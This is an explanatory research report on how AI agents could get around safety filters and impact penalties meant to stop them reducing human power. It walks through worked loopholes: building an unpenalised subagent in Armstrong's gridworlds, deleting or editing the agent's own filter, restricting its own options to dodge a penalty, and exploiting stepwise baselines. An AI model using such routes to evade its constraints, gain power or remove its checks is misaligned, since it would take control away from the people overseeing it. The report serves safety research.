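# How subagents, successors and self-modification could defeat a rule against reducing human power

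## What a human-power filter is, and three possible ways around it

An AI agent is a system that picks actions to get a task done, such as steering a car or running a company's purchasing. One of the oldest worries in AI safety is that a capable agent might gather money, computing power and control over shared resources, even if nobody asked it to, because these help with almost any task. People would then have less say over what happens. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites eight works that argue for some version of this.

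One possible safeguard is a two-stage decision rule, which this report calls a *human-power filter*. The agent first discards every action that it predicts would reduce human power, meaning people's ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes they might want. It then picks the best remaining action for the task. The name is not an established one, and researchers proved most of the relevant results for similar rules rather than this exact one.

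An agent may be able to get around the filter by making or changing agents. It could build a helper that has no filter, hand its job to a replacement, or edit its filtering code. Whether any of these works depends on the details of the rule.

### The two-stage rule

Let H(*a*, *k*) be the human power that the agent predicts *k* steps after action *a*. The prediction comes from the agent's *world model*, its internal account of what follows from each action. Let B(*k*) be the human power in some comparison world at the same moment (the *baseline*), τ a *tolerance* for small losses, and *h* the number of steps that the filter checks. Then:

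1. Keep action *a* only if H(*a*, *k*) ≥ B(*k*) − τ for every *k* from 1 to *h*.
2. Among the actions kept, take the one with the highest task value.

This report measures power in bits, using the measure that Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. A person who is certain of achieving whichever of *k* different goals they choose has log₂ *k* bits of power, so each lost bit halves the options. The paper also briefly mentions the idea of a filter, under which an agent could optimise some other quantity on condition that long-term human power never decreases, or never falls below its starting value. Heitzig and Potham warn that there may be no course of action that satisfies this condition, and they study a different rule instead.

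Engineers have worked out the filter-then-optimise pattern in far more detail under the name of *shielding*. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield in advance from a formal safety requirement and a coarse model of the environment. In one version, the shield gives the learning agent a list of safe actions at each step, and the agent chooses freely among them. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) states as a proposition that once a correct shield has removed the forbidden actions, every policy over the remaining actions is safe. This guarantee holds however clever the policy is and whatever it aims at. But "safe" here means staying inside a specified set of states of a specified system, so if the specification leaves out subagents, the guarantee applies only to a world without them.

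Bengio and colleagues describe a current design that has both a baseline and a tolerance, although it screens for harm rather than lost human power. Their guardrail withholds an output when its predicted log-odds of causing harm exceed those of abstaining by more than a threshold. A safe fallback can then replace it.

A filter that tolerates no loss of human power can leave an agent with no permitted actions. Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024), in *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, report that shields with a zero allowance for violations never produced a safe action in their case studies. A filter that tolerates too much loss can fail to prevent harm. In the simulations of *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a guardrail with access to the true probabilities of harm kept deaths near zero at tight thresholds, but deaths were common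 at a threshold of 0.1, presumably because a one-in-ten risk per action compounds over an episode.

### Filter versus penalty

The better-known alternative is an *impact penalty*, a cost subtracted from the agent's reward for how far it changes the world. In the form used by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent maximises

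reward − β × deviation from the baseline,

where β sets the exchange rate between the two. They prefer this to a hard constraint, and their reason is an omelette. An agent that must never do anything irreversible can't break eggs, however much anyone wants breakfast. Under a penalty, a large enough reward outweighs the eggs, while the small gain from a short cut doesn't outweigh a broken vase.

A human-power filter deliberately gives up that flexibility. Under a penalty with any fixed β, a high enough task value can outweigh any finite loss of human power, but no task value can restore an action that the filter has discarded. The penalty also needs tuning. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that the agent does nothing if the weight is too high and is harmful if it is too low, and that lowering the weight gradually is safe only if there is a usable middle range and people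 can tell when they have left it. A filter has a similar problem, because its tolerance and baseline have to be chosen well.

### Three baselines

All the usual baselines come from the work on penalties. Two of them rely on a *no-op*, the action of doing nothing for one step. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

The *starting-state baseline* compares the present with the world as it was when the agent began, so it also counts changes the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a dish on a sushi conveyor belt that is about to reach a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take it off the belt. A human-power filter could fail similarly when someone is about to sign a long lease that would reduce their options. Even doing nothing (the no-op) may then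 fail the test, leaving only actions that stop the signing.

The *inaction baseline* is the world in which the agent had done nothing since the start. Changes that other people make then appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. But this baseline introduces a new problem, called *offsetting*. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect its reward and then put the vase back, because the vase broke in the comparison world. A filter that counts only losses wouldn't require the agent to undo its effects like this, but it would let an agent that had given people extra power take that power away again later.

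The *stepwise inaction baseline* is a comparison world that keeps the agent's past actions and replaces only its present one with a no-op. This removes the incentive to offset. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) notes that it also removes the incentive for useful offsetting, in which an agent prevents a delayed side effect of its own earlier action.

Neither kind of inaction is reliably safe, a point that *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) treats as fundamental. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that stops steering a car as it approaches an obstacle at speed. Where doing nothing would be a disaster for people, the filter's baseline is so low that almost any action passes.

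### Subagents, successors and self-modification

A *subagent* is a separate helper system that an agent builds, starts or instructs, and that then acts on its own. Naiff and Goel observe that a subagent gets around a restriction only if the original agent isn't controlling it when it begins to act; otherwise its actions are the agent's actions. A *successor* takes over the original agent's role, and may be a later version of the same system. In *self-modification*, an agent changes its own policy, goals or screening code.

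When an agent builds a subagent, the filter still screens the original agent, but the subagent now does the damage. A successor has a filter only if someone or something installs one. An agent that modifies itself can remove its filter and carry on with the same job. In all three cases, the filter has to judge a step, such as writing a program, handing over a password or editing a file, that takes away nobody's options at the moment it happens.

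### An example with invented numbers

Suppose one person can now reach 8 different outcomes, which is 3 bits. The agent has three actions, and the numbers in the table are made up. "Outcomes open" is the number of outcomes the person could still bring about if they acted at that moment.

| Action | Task value | Outcomes open after one step | Outcomes open after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 (3 bits) | 8 (3 bits) |
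| Take over a shared resource | 10 | 2 (1 bit) | 2 (1 bit) |
| Build a subagent that takes it over one step later | 9 | 8 (3 bits) | 2 (1 bit) |

Nothing else happens in this world, so all three baselines give 3 bits. With a tolerance of 1 bit, an action passes if it leaves the person at least 2 bits (four outcomes).

A filter that checks only the next step discards the takeover and keeps the other two actions. Building the subagent scores 9 and the other action scores 0, so the optimiser builds the subagent. The person still ends up with 1 bit, as they would with no filter, but one step later. The agent gets one point less task value than it would without the filter.

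If the filter checks two steps, using a world model that predicts what the subagent will do, it rejects both the takeover and the creation of the subagent, so the agent does nothing. Two steps are enough only because the subagent acts at step two. If it waited until step three, creating it would pass the filter again.

A penalty with the same one-step check does no better. If it subtracts β for each lost bit, the takeover scores 10 − 2β and the subagent still scores 9, so the agent chooses the subagent whenever β is above 0.5.

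This workaround depends partly on measuring power as a snapshot. A measure that forecast what the person could achieve later, given the subagent's presence, would show the loss as soon as the subagent existed. Heitzig and Potham's measure looks forward in this way.

### Why optimising after filtering finds the gap

The agent in the example can get around its filter without wanting to. The takeover scores 10 because control of the resource helps with the task, so any other route to the same control gets most of that score. If the filter removes the top-ranked option, the next one is quite likely to be a variant of it.

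Alignment researchers call this the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes how an agent told to maximise a reward subject to constraints tends to settle on something very close to the banned behaviour, and possibly just as dangerous. An encyclopedia-style article, *Nearest unblocked strategy*, lists three conditions for expecting the problem: the system must search for actions by their consequences, the domain must be too rich for anyone to describe every action close to the blocked one, and the designers must have failed to specify everything they value. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because somebody who bans the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none of them serves the same purpose.

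This problem affects a human-power filter less than a list of forbidden acts, because the filter tests for an effect, and one test covers the takeover, the subagent and any other route that the world model predicts correctly. The filter is still vulnerable wherever the predicted loss of human power differs from the real loss, and a strong optimiser choosing from a large set of actions will tend to find those cases. *Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends instead that the agent use only strategies that people have positively approved. That closes many gaps but gives up most of what makes a capable agent useful.

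### Five questions for every case

1. **Does the world model predict the subagent?** If the model treats the new program as inert text, the last cell of the table reads 8 and no horizon helps. Alshiekh and colleagues allow a shield's model to be coarse, but it has to be conservative about how the real environment can behave. A model without subagents isn't conservative if the agent can build one.

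2. **How far ahead does the filter check?** Alshiekh and colleagues use a car heading for a cliff: it has to brake long before anything abnormal is detectable. Pandya and colleagues put the ideal formally, as the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure at every later time. In practice a short check sometimes does fine. Reed and colleagues tested a spacecraft policy, trained on its imaging task alone, that broke the safety rules in 55.3% of runs without a shield. One-step, two-step and longer-horizon shields cut that to 0.4%, 0.6% and 0.2%. They put the similarity down to overly cautious transition probabilities in their model. It's also relevant that nothing in the imaging task rewarded a danger timed to arrive just after the check ended, and in the example above something does.

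3. **What is the baseline?** Move the example on by one step, so that the subagent exists and is about to act. Under stepwise inaction the comparison world now contains the takeover, the baseline drops to 1 bit, and the loss disappears from the accounts. Krakovna and colleagues found the same fault with an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt: by the time the vase breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. Their repair is to judge the action as soon as the agent has taken it, by running both worlds forward with the agent idle, far enough that the vase breaks in one and stays whole in the other. The inaction baseline stays at 3 bits, so only actions that stop the subagent would pass. Stepwise comparison also renews the tolerance each time: at 1 bit per step, the person can go from 8 outcomes to 4, to 2, to 1, without a single action failing.

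4. **Whose abilities does the rule measure?** A human-power filter counts what people can do. Some of the best-studied impact penalties, including attainable utility preservation (AUP), count what the agent itself can do. Such a measure is *indexical*, and a subagent's abilities don't enter it directly.

5. **Does the filter screen its own removal?** Replace "build a subagent" in the table with "delete the filter". The person still has 8 outcomes after one step, and the agent is then free to take over the resource. Here a longer horizon may not help at all. If the filter predicts the future by assuming that the agent stays idle after its present action, a subagent still shows up, because it is part of the world that keeps moving. The edited agent doesn't, because the forecast holds it still, and the count reads 8 at every horizon. Catching the deletion takes a world model that predicts what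 the agent itself would do without its filter. That model is open to editing too: Naiff and Goel argue that an agent under an impact limit has an incentive to alter its own world model until harmful plans come out as low-impact, and in 2023 they found little written on the problem.

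## Armstrong's gridworld: a subagent that cancels an impact penalty

Researchers have worked out the subagent problem in most detail for an impact penalty called attainable utility preservation (AUP). Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed it in *Conservative Agency* as protection against badly written goals. If the designers of a factory robot give it the wrong goal, they can correct the goal later, but they can't repair everything the robot has broken by then. They want the robot to remain able to pursue the right goal. Nobody can write that goal down in advance, so AUP uses stand-ins called *auxiliary reward functions* and penalizes the agent for any action that changes how well it could pursue them.

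Let Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the total reward the agent could expect under stand-in *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and afterwards did whatever was best for *i*. Later rewards count for less, by a *discount factor* γ per step. Writing ∅ for the no-op, the penalty is

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅) |.

The agent maximises its task reward minus λ × penalty ÷ scale. The scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(*s*, ∅), and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The formula compares each action with doing nothing at the same moment, which is the stepwise inaction baseline.

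The stand-ins can be randomly generated reward functions. Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in *gridworlds*, small simulated worlds of squares, where a careless agent might push a crate into a corner it can't be moved out of. Five random functions were enough to discourage such side effects. They attribute this to a correlation between abilities, since an agent that has wrecked its surroundings is worse at most things.

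The absolute value bars in the formula penalize gains in ability as much as losses. A penalty on losses alone would leave an agent that expects a shutdown free to hide in the factory, because hiding increases its abilities compared with being off. Turner later came to see limiting power gains as the main use of AUP for very capable agents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a version of the penalty computed from the agent's beliefs.

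The penalty is indexical because every Q in the formula refers to what this particular agent could do. A subagent's abilities therefore count only if the original agent can use them.

### Two buttons and some spare parts

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Stuart Armstrong turned this into a set of loopholes. His gridworld contains a robot, A, which can move one square per turn, handle objects in the eight surrounding squares, speak, or do nothing. Three pieces beside it fit together to form a second robot, the subagent SA, with the same abilities.

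A blue button in the east gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on it, so A needn't go there itself. A door just west of the button lets robots through only eastwards.

The penalty is based on a single auxiliary reward, which is 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. A is penalized for changes in its ability to make this happen. Pressing the button does nothing interesting in itself, but Armstrong suggests that readers who want a reason to keep robots away can imagine that a robot lingering there might escape into the real world.

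A starts eight moves from the red button, so its ability to get red pressed is γ⁸. Armstrong doesn't give γ a value. With γ = 0.9, that ability is 0.43 at eight moves and 0.90 at one move. A's full objective is the blue reward minus ω times the penalty, where ω is a positive weight.

### Building the subagent, then doing nothing

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, A can avoid the penalty by building SA and then doing nothing on every later turn. On those turns the penalty compares doing nothing with doing nothing, so it is zero whatever SA does. Only building SA could incur a penalty.

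A can build SA without incurring a penalty. While A assembles the pieces, its fastest way to get the red button pressed is still to walk there, and it stays as far away as if it had waited. The two values compared on each turn of work are therefore both 0.43. A programs SA to stay idle for its first two turns and then do whatever A wanted it to do. The idle turns are there in case the red button is very close, since a subagent that could reach it sooner than A would raise A's score. Finally, A attaches the legs and switches SA on.

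Armstrong also sketches a more general program for less tidy cases. If A tries to get red pressed, SA helps or hinders it just enough to keep A's score where it was. Once it's clear that A is doing something else, SA is free of this constraint. The penalty depends on what would happen if A tried to get red pressed, but A never tries, so SA never has to help or hinder it.

One commenter thought this might be circular, because SA's behaviour depends on which of A's actions is best for pressing red, and that depends on SA's behaviour. Armstrong replied that SA doesn't need a theory of A's intentions. A can program SA to get out of the way as soon as A moves, and then walking towards red is A's best way to get red pressed.

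### Looking further ahead

The natural repair is to run both worlds forward before comparing them, as Krakovna and colleagues did for the vase on the conveyor belt. AUP needs this for other reasons too. Turner and colleagues describe an agent whose only auxiliary reward is for staying switched on, and which will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Disabling it at once is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. Doing nothing for one step is worth 9, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next. The penalty for disabling it at once is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would make it 10. A *rollout*, which simulates the agent staying idle for several steps after each option, restores the full difference.

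Armstrong considers rollouts in which A follows some fixed policy π₀, which need not be inaction. The loophole remains if π₀ differs from what A really does. SA is programmed to preserve A's ability to press red as long as A follows π₀, and to do as it pleases once A departs from it. Suppose π₀ has A step left every turn. In the rollouts, A steps left and SA preserves A's ability to press red. In reality, A stands still, so SA is free to do as it pleases from the start.

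The trick fails if π₀ is inaction, as in the published versions, because A's real behaviour then matches the forecast. SA can't tell the two apart, so it must behave in reality as it does in the forecast. In an early version of Armstrong's post, A signalled by spinning on the spot. Armstrong corrected the post after a reader called Gurkenglas noticed that spinning would incur a large penalty, because the forecast after spinning would show SA acting without restraint and the forecast after waiting wouldn't.

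The repair therefore penalizes A, when it switches SA on, for what SA will go on to do. Armstrong says the comparison in effect becomes an inaction baseline that starts when A builds SA.

A may even gain from that change of baseline. On a winding road, a stepwise penalty with idle rollouts penalizes a self-driving car for every turn of the wheel, because letting go would cause a crash each time. If the car's controller builds another driver and then sits still, it faces only one comparison, at the start.

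### The inaction baseline

Nothing in Armstrong's world moves by itself, so if A had never acted it would still be eight moves from red. The baseline stays at 0.43 throughout. He begins with a penalty on gains alone:

penalty = max(0, A's ability now − 0.43).

Every square less than eight moves from red now carries a penalty. The short corridor to the blue button runs past red, while a long, winding one stays away from red and takes 28 turns. The table uses γ = 0.9 and assumes that A would need the same nine turns as SA for the short corridor. It also allows five turns for building SA, since Armstrong gives no building time.

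| Plan | Turns until blue is pressed | Discounted reward | Penalty when a robot is one move from red |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes the short corridor | 9 | 0.39 | 0.47 × ω |
| A takes the winding corridor | 28 | 0.05 | none (never gets that close) |
| A builds SA, which takes the short corridor | 14 | 0.23 | 0 |

With ω = 1, the penalty on that square alone exceeds the reward for walking the short corridor, and A would also incur smaller penalties on the squares before it. A strongly penalised agent working alone therefore goes the long way round. Building SA is better if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

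SA is one move from red and could press it on the next turn, but A has hardwired it to keep walking. The penalty is based on what A could bring about, and A is still at the start, eight moves from red. A's score is therefore 0.43 before, during and after the walk.

This works only if A gives up control of SA. If SA would obey when A shouted "go south!", A could get red pressed in one turn, so its ability would be 0.90 and the penalty of 0.47 would return. A also has to finalize SA's program before SA has legs, because an almost finished robot that A can still reprogram adds to A's abilities.

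SA still has to avoid pressing the red button, whereas A had to avoid even becoming able to press it. Suppose the red button lay in the short corridor, so that any robot going that way had to step on it. A's best way of getting it pressed would then be to wait for SA to arrive, and A's ability to get it pressed would rise from γ⁷, or 0.48, to 1 as SA approached.

Armstrong makes the difference between SA and A clearer with a variant in which the red button gives a reward only if a robot stays on it for an odd number of turns. SA can cross the button by pausing for one extra turn, but A can't, because its ability rises as soon as it gets close, whatever it intends to do there.

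In some worlds, using a subagent incurs the smallest penalty even if building it adds to the penalty. Without the one-way door, robots can return from the blue button to the red one, and the end of the winding corridor is within eight moves of the red button as well. Every route A could walk now incurs a penalty, so A does better by staying where it is and sending SA.

### Becoming powerful

A shorter walk to a button is only a small gain in power. *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020), which Armstrong posted a few weeks before the main post, gives an example where more power is at stake. Here A is in a very long corridor with the blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the wall contain glowing squares, and a robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on. The red button is walled off, so only a teleporting robot can press it.

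A starts two moves from a teleporter and could press red in three turns, so at γ = 0.9 the value of pressing red is 0.73. Moving one step closer would raise that value to 0.81, moving one step away would lower it to 0.66, and AUP penalizes both changes. If the penalty's weight is large enough, A zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter, and never becomes powerful, so up to this point the penalty does what its designers wanted.

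Armstrong then puts robot parts within A's reach. A builds SA without changing its own distance from the teleporter, then does nothing. SA walks to the glowing square, gains the ability to teleport, and presses the blue button. If the task requires A itself to be on the button, SA can cripple A and carry it there.

Flo, who summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, wondered how free SA would be, since it has to keep A's abilities constant and A should incur a large penalty for building something that will weaken A. Armstrong replied that SA has the same objective as A, including the penalty, which still refers to A rather than to SA. Because SA can teleport, having to keep A's abilities fixed constrains it only mildly. He agreed that a carelessly built subagent would trigger the penalty, but A needs to find only one design that doesn't.

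This depends on A being capable. In a gridworld, a person can work out the right program by hand. With thirty auxiliary rewards in a complicated world, SA would have to balance A's ability to achieve each of them, and nobody has demonstrated that in a trained system. Armstrong expects SA to manage this because it would be intelligent too and doesn't need to bring the penalty to zero. A useful agent probably incurs some penalty anyway, so it would still benefit from building a subagent that only lowers the penalty.

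### Why limits on losing ability hold

The result changes when the penalty is for losses of ability. Armstrong moves the red button so that A starts 15 moves away, with an ability of 0.21, and supplies parts for a subagent without legs. A can make SA mobile only by giving up its own legs. If SA then ignores A's orders, A loses the 0.21 whether or not SA presses the red button. If SA stays off it, A can't get it pressed, and if SA presses it, there is nothing left to attain because the button gives its reward only once. A can avoid the penalty by building a subagent that obeys it, because A could then order SA onto the button, and the pair would keep the ability that the penalty was meant to preserve.

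The proof behind this, in the sequence of posts that Armstrong collected as *Subagents and impact measures*, is short. A's measured ability is the best result A could get by choosing its own behaviour, with SA reacting as programmed. The pair's ability is the best result they could get if both chose freely. The pair can always copy what A would have done alone, so

ability of the pair ≥ measured ability of A.

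A penalty on losses shrinks as ability rises. The pair is at least as able as A, so its penalty would be no larger than A's, and keeping A's penalty low also keeps the pair's low. A penalty on gains grows with ability, so keeping A's penalty low doesn't limit the pair's. A can stay at 0.43 and incur no penalty while the pair could reach 0.90.

One remaining limit is that what A and SA actually bring about can't exceed A's measured ability, because A's actual behaviour is among the options it could choose from. SA can therefore walk past the red button but not over it.

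AUP penalizes both gains and losses, so SA has to satisfy both rules. If SA takes the only set of legs, it can stay within eight moves of the red button, ready to press it if A gives the order, while making sure that pressing it would take exactly eight turns. A's ability then stays at 0.43 forever. Armstrong compares this to carrying very little cash but keeping a bank card. In the extreme case, SA encloses A in a box and promises to obey A in circumstances that will never occur.

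A safety designer would want the reverse of these results, because preventing a capable agent from secretly gaining power matters more than preventing it from secretly losing power.

### Three penalties compared

Armstrong applied the same analysis to two other measures. One is Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability*, which scores how easily the agent could get from its present state to each possible state of the world, with lower scores for states that take longer to reach. The penalty is the average drop in these scores relative to the baseline, ignoring increases. Pushing a box into a corner incurs a large penalty because every arrangement with the box elsewhere becomes unreachable.

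The other measure, which isn't indexical, is the *twenty billion questions* method proposed in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017). It describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of answers.

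The table combines Armstrong's verdicts. "Cancelled" means that a subagent lets the agent escape the penalty.

| Penalty | What it charges for | Can A build a subagent without penalty? | Cancelled under stepwise inaction? | Cancelled under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes to facts about the world | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Losses in A's ability to reach states | Yes | Yes | No |
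| AUP | Gains and losses in A's ability to earn auxiliary rewards | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

The stepwise column is the same for all three because an idle agent always matches its own baseline, whatever the penalty measures. Those entries assume no idle rollouts. If idle rollouts are used, the last column is the better guide.

Relative reachability resists subagents better than AUP because it ignores gains. Krakovna and colleagues treat that as a separate design choice, which can be made either way for both measures. If AUP penalized only losses, it would resist subagents equally well, but it would also let the agent hide from its off switch. Relative reachability would have AUP's loophole if it penalized gains. The "No" in its row is also less reassuring than it looks, because Naiff and Goel point out that the measure lets a subagent gain power, and that a powerful enough agent can do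 a great deal of damage while remaining able to reach almost any state.

The "twenty billion questions" penalty measures impact by changes to a long list of facts about the world. It allows A to build SA, because adding a robot in a corner need not change facts such as the air pressure in Dhaka. It then penalises A for what SA does as if A had done it itself. This protection depends on the list being so varied that no agent can become powerful without changing some of the facts. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI already in control of the world could set every answer as it liked, so the penalty has to work before an AI gains that control.

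### The boulder, and restrictions without a subagent

The obvious response is to count SA's abilities in A's penalty. When SA stands next to the red button, it could turn south, so A's penalty should include that ability.

But this requires a rule for identifying subagents and a list of what each could do. Armstrong imagines A sending a boulder rolling past the red button. Nobody would say that the boulder could have decided to turn south. But SA's program determines its path just as completely as momentum determines the boulder's, and A can make SA as simple as it likes, down to a machine that only goes straight. There is no obvious point between SA and the boulder at which it stops making sense to ask what the object could have done.

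Naiff and Goel note that the agent could persuade a human to do its bidding instead of building a subagent. In the comments under Armstrong's post, one reader considered dropping the no-op term from AUP, so that the agent would be penalized for its total ability rather than for the change in it. The reader thought this would give the agent a reason to stop any human from becoming good at the auxiliary goal, because the formula doesn't distinguish humans from subagents. The reader compared the problem to deciding whether a child who breaks a vase or the child's parents are to blame, which takes a complicated web of social rules. A robust impact measure might need to contain something similar.

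Turner disagreed, calling responsibility "a red herring in impact measurement" and saying that simple measures already worked in complex environments. He thought the measure should track the agent's power, without needing to assign blame. Armstrong's boulder example gives some support to leaving blame out, since assigning it would require the boundary between agents and objects that Armstrong couldn't draw. But the example doesn't provide a measure of power that keeps working when the agent is trying to lower its score. Turner had called finding one the main open challenge in impact measurement when he commented on the teleporter example.

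Another commenter suggested using the state just before A's action as the baseline, as though doing nothing meant that no time passed. Armstrong answered that this would spoil the comparison for any reward that varies with time, and that it wouldn't stop A from building SA.

He also thought the focus on subagents was too narrow. An AUP score depends on what the agent could do in future, so an agent can lower its score by removing some of its own options. In the first gridworld, suppose A can make itself unable to change direction while walking. It could then go down the short corridor, straight past the red button, without ever being able to step on it. A would get the blue reward without a penalty or a subagent, after nine turns plus the time needed to modify itself.

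This is a form of self-modification, and in one sense it is harmless, because A really has given up the ability to press red. It becomes a problem when A gives up the options that the penalty counts but keeps the ones that matter. A subagent makes this easy to arrange, because A can write very precise conditions into the subagent's program.

### Turner's revised penalty

Three days after Armstrong's main post, Turner published a redesign of AUP for superhuman agents. He dropped the auxiliary rewards and instead penalized the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own task goal. An agent can easily keep its ability to press an irrelevant red button constant while its real power grows. If its task is to press a blue button, it is much harder for it to become better at that task without incurring the new penalty.

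His final version also ignores the reward from the present action and charges only for gains. Let V(*s*) be the best total task reward available from state *s*, and Q(*s*, ∅) the best available after one step of doing nothing. The penalty is

λ × max(0, expected V after *a* − expected V after ∅) ÷ (V(*s*) − Q(*s*, ∅)).

The denominator is what the agent loses by idling for a step. It keeps the penalty from shrinking when the agent is already so powerful that no single action changes its prospects much. If it would lose nothing by idling, the agent idles. In the off-switch gridworld, the original AUP agent without rollouts disabled the switch for any λ up to 1, while the revised agent did so only for λ up to 0.125.

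The argument against subagents is that the agent has no reason to build a machine that holds V down. The agent's real objective is task reward minus penalty, so its value can never exceed V. Holding V down therefore also limits how well the agent can expect to do.

Armstrong sent Turner a way for A to build SA without a penalty. Turner published it in an appendix and credited Ofer with pointing out the issue first. Suppose SA takes *N* turns to build. If A finishes on time, SA spends its first turn restraining A and then pursues the task. If A pauses for one turn during construction, SA arrives a turn late but starts the task immediately. The pair loses one turn in both cases, so building and pausing have the same value, and the penalty for building is zero. Once SA exists, A does nothing for ever.

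Turner accepted the example and largely agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis that AUP fails if an agent can add arbitrary restrictions to its own future actions. He still expected a solution. He wrote that critics had declared AUP doomed several times before, and each time the fault had turned out to be a design choice he could change. He also admitted that this fault had survived all his other improvements, which was some evidence that it was harder to fix.

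The redesign also weakens the protection against side effects. With random auxiliary rewards, the agent is penalized for breaking a vase because this changes how well it could do on every auxiliary reward that involves vases. An agent penalized only for changes in its ability to achieve its own goal can break any vase that is irrelevant to its task. Turner thought this acceptable for very capable systems, where he saw the pursuit of power as the larger danger.

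### From the agent's abilities to people's

Armstrong's results concern what the agent can do, so applying them to a human-power filter takes some inference. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) distinguishes AUP, which protects the agent's own options, from its own rule, which first excludes actions that are unacceptable for the recipient of care and then lets the agent pursue its objective among the remaining actions.

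A filter of this kind tests for effects on people, so it closes the gap SA used in the short corridor, as long as the world model predicts where SA will go. No one has to decide whether SA is an agent or a boulder. The filter also checks only for losses, and Armstrong's limits held for losses. But his proof doesn't carry over, because it compares A with a pair that includes A, and people aren't part of that pair.

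The argument about idling under a stepwise baseline does carry over, because it doesn't depend on what the rule measures. Armstrong's conditional programs have a counterpart too, because human power, like A's ability to press red, depends on what someone could achieve if they tried. An agent could build a subagent that takes over a shared resource but gives way whenever a person tries to use it, and a filter would count that person's options as intact. Giving way matters more here than in the gridworld, because A was never going to ask and people might. But it does little for people who don't know they can ask, or who want an outcome the filter doesn't count.

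## Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power used as a filter

Armstrong's subagent gets around AUP because AUP measures what one agent can do. A human-power filter needs a measure of what people can do, and Heitzig and Potham (2025) worked one out in detail in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Their August 2026 revision derives most of the formulas from explicit axioms.

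Heitzig and Potham propose their measure of human power mainly as a goal for an AI system to pursue gently, in place of any task. They mention using it as a constraint in two short passages and prove nothing about filters or subagents, so the analysis of filters below is inferred from their formulas.

### From one goal to long-term power

In this measure, a goal is any set of states of the world that a person might want, such as all the states in which they are at home. Heitzig and Potham take a wide range of possible goals and ask how well a person would do at each one if they wanted it, without trying to find out which goals people really have. Every state of the world must satisfy at least one goal in the range.

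A person's *capability* C for a goal is 1 if they have already attained it. Otherwise

C(now) = γₕ × expected C(next step),

where γₕ is a discount factor slightly below 1. So C is the probability of attaining the goal, marked down for waiting. With γₕ = 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to attain in ten steps scores 0.90. To work out the expectation, the agent has to predict what the person would do if they had this goal, and what everyone else would do. It also has to predict its own future behaviour.

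*Individual power* combines the capabilities for all the possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ.

The exponent ζ gives more weight to goals a person can attain reliably. Suppose a person can attain any of eight goals for certain, and ignore discounting. With ζ = 2, the sum is 8 × 1² = 8, which gives 3 bits. If they could attain each goal only with probability one half, the sum would be 8 × (½)² = 2, which gives 1 bit. Without the exponent, the second case would give 2 bits.

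The axioms require only that ζ is above 1. Heitzig and Potham argue for 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. At that value, someone who can choose freely among eight outcomes has 3 bits of power, someone whose outcome is fixed has 0, and someone whose outcome depends on the roll of an eight-sided die has −3.

*Aggregate power* combines different people:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI).

With ξ = 1 and goals that people are certain to attain, a person with n options adds 1/n to the sum, so people with few options contribute the most. For two people with eight options each, the sum is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, so P is 2 bits.

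A filter based on P would allow one person's loss to be offset by another's gain. If two people have eight options each, an agent could cut one person's options to five and leave P unchanged by raising the other's to twenty, since 1/5 + 1/20 equals 1/8 + 1/8. Some losses can't be offset this way. With ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one of them can make up for taking the other's last binary choice. With ξ = 3, even gains to seven others can't. To protect every individual, a filter would have to check each person's I separately, and it would more often reject every action. P also falls as the number of people grows, so a filter based on P could count a birth as a loss. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties with population ethics, and with deciding who counts as human, in very large settings.

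*Long-term power* adds up the future:

L = −log₂ E[(Σₙ γᵣⁿ × 2^(−ηPₙ))^ρ].

Here Pₙ is aggregate power *n* steps from now, γᵣ is the agent's own discount factor, and E averages over possible futures. The parameter η sets the aversion to power that is uneven over time, and ρ sets the aversion to uncertainty. For one person, with ξ, η and ρ all set to 1, each future step adds 1/8 to the sum if the person then has eight options and 1/2 if they have two. A larger sum means less power, so periods of low power count for more than periods of high power.

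L is hard to interpret directly. For example, a person who keeps 3 bits of power forever, with γᵣ = 0.99, has an L of about −3.6. The *long-run level*, which is the constant amount of power that would give the same L, is easier to read. For this person it is 3 bits.

### What the measure is for

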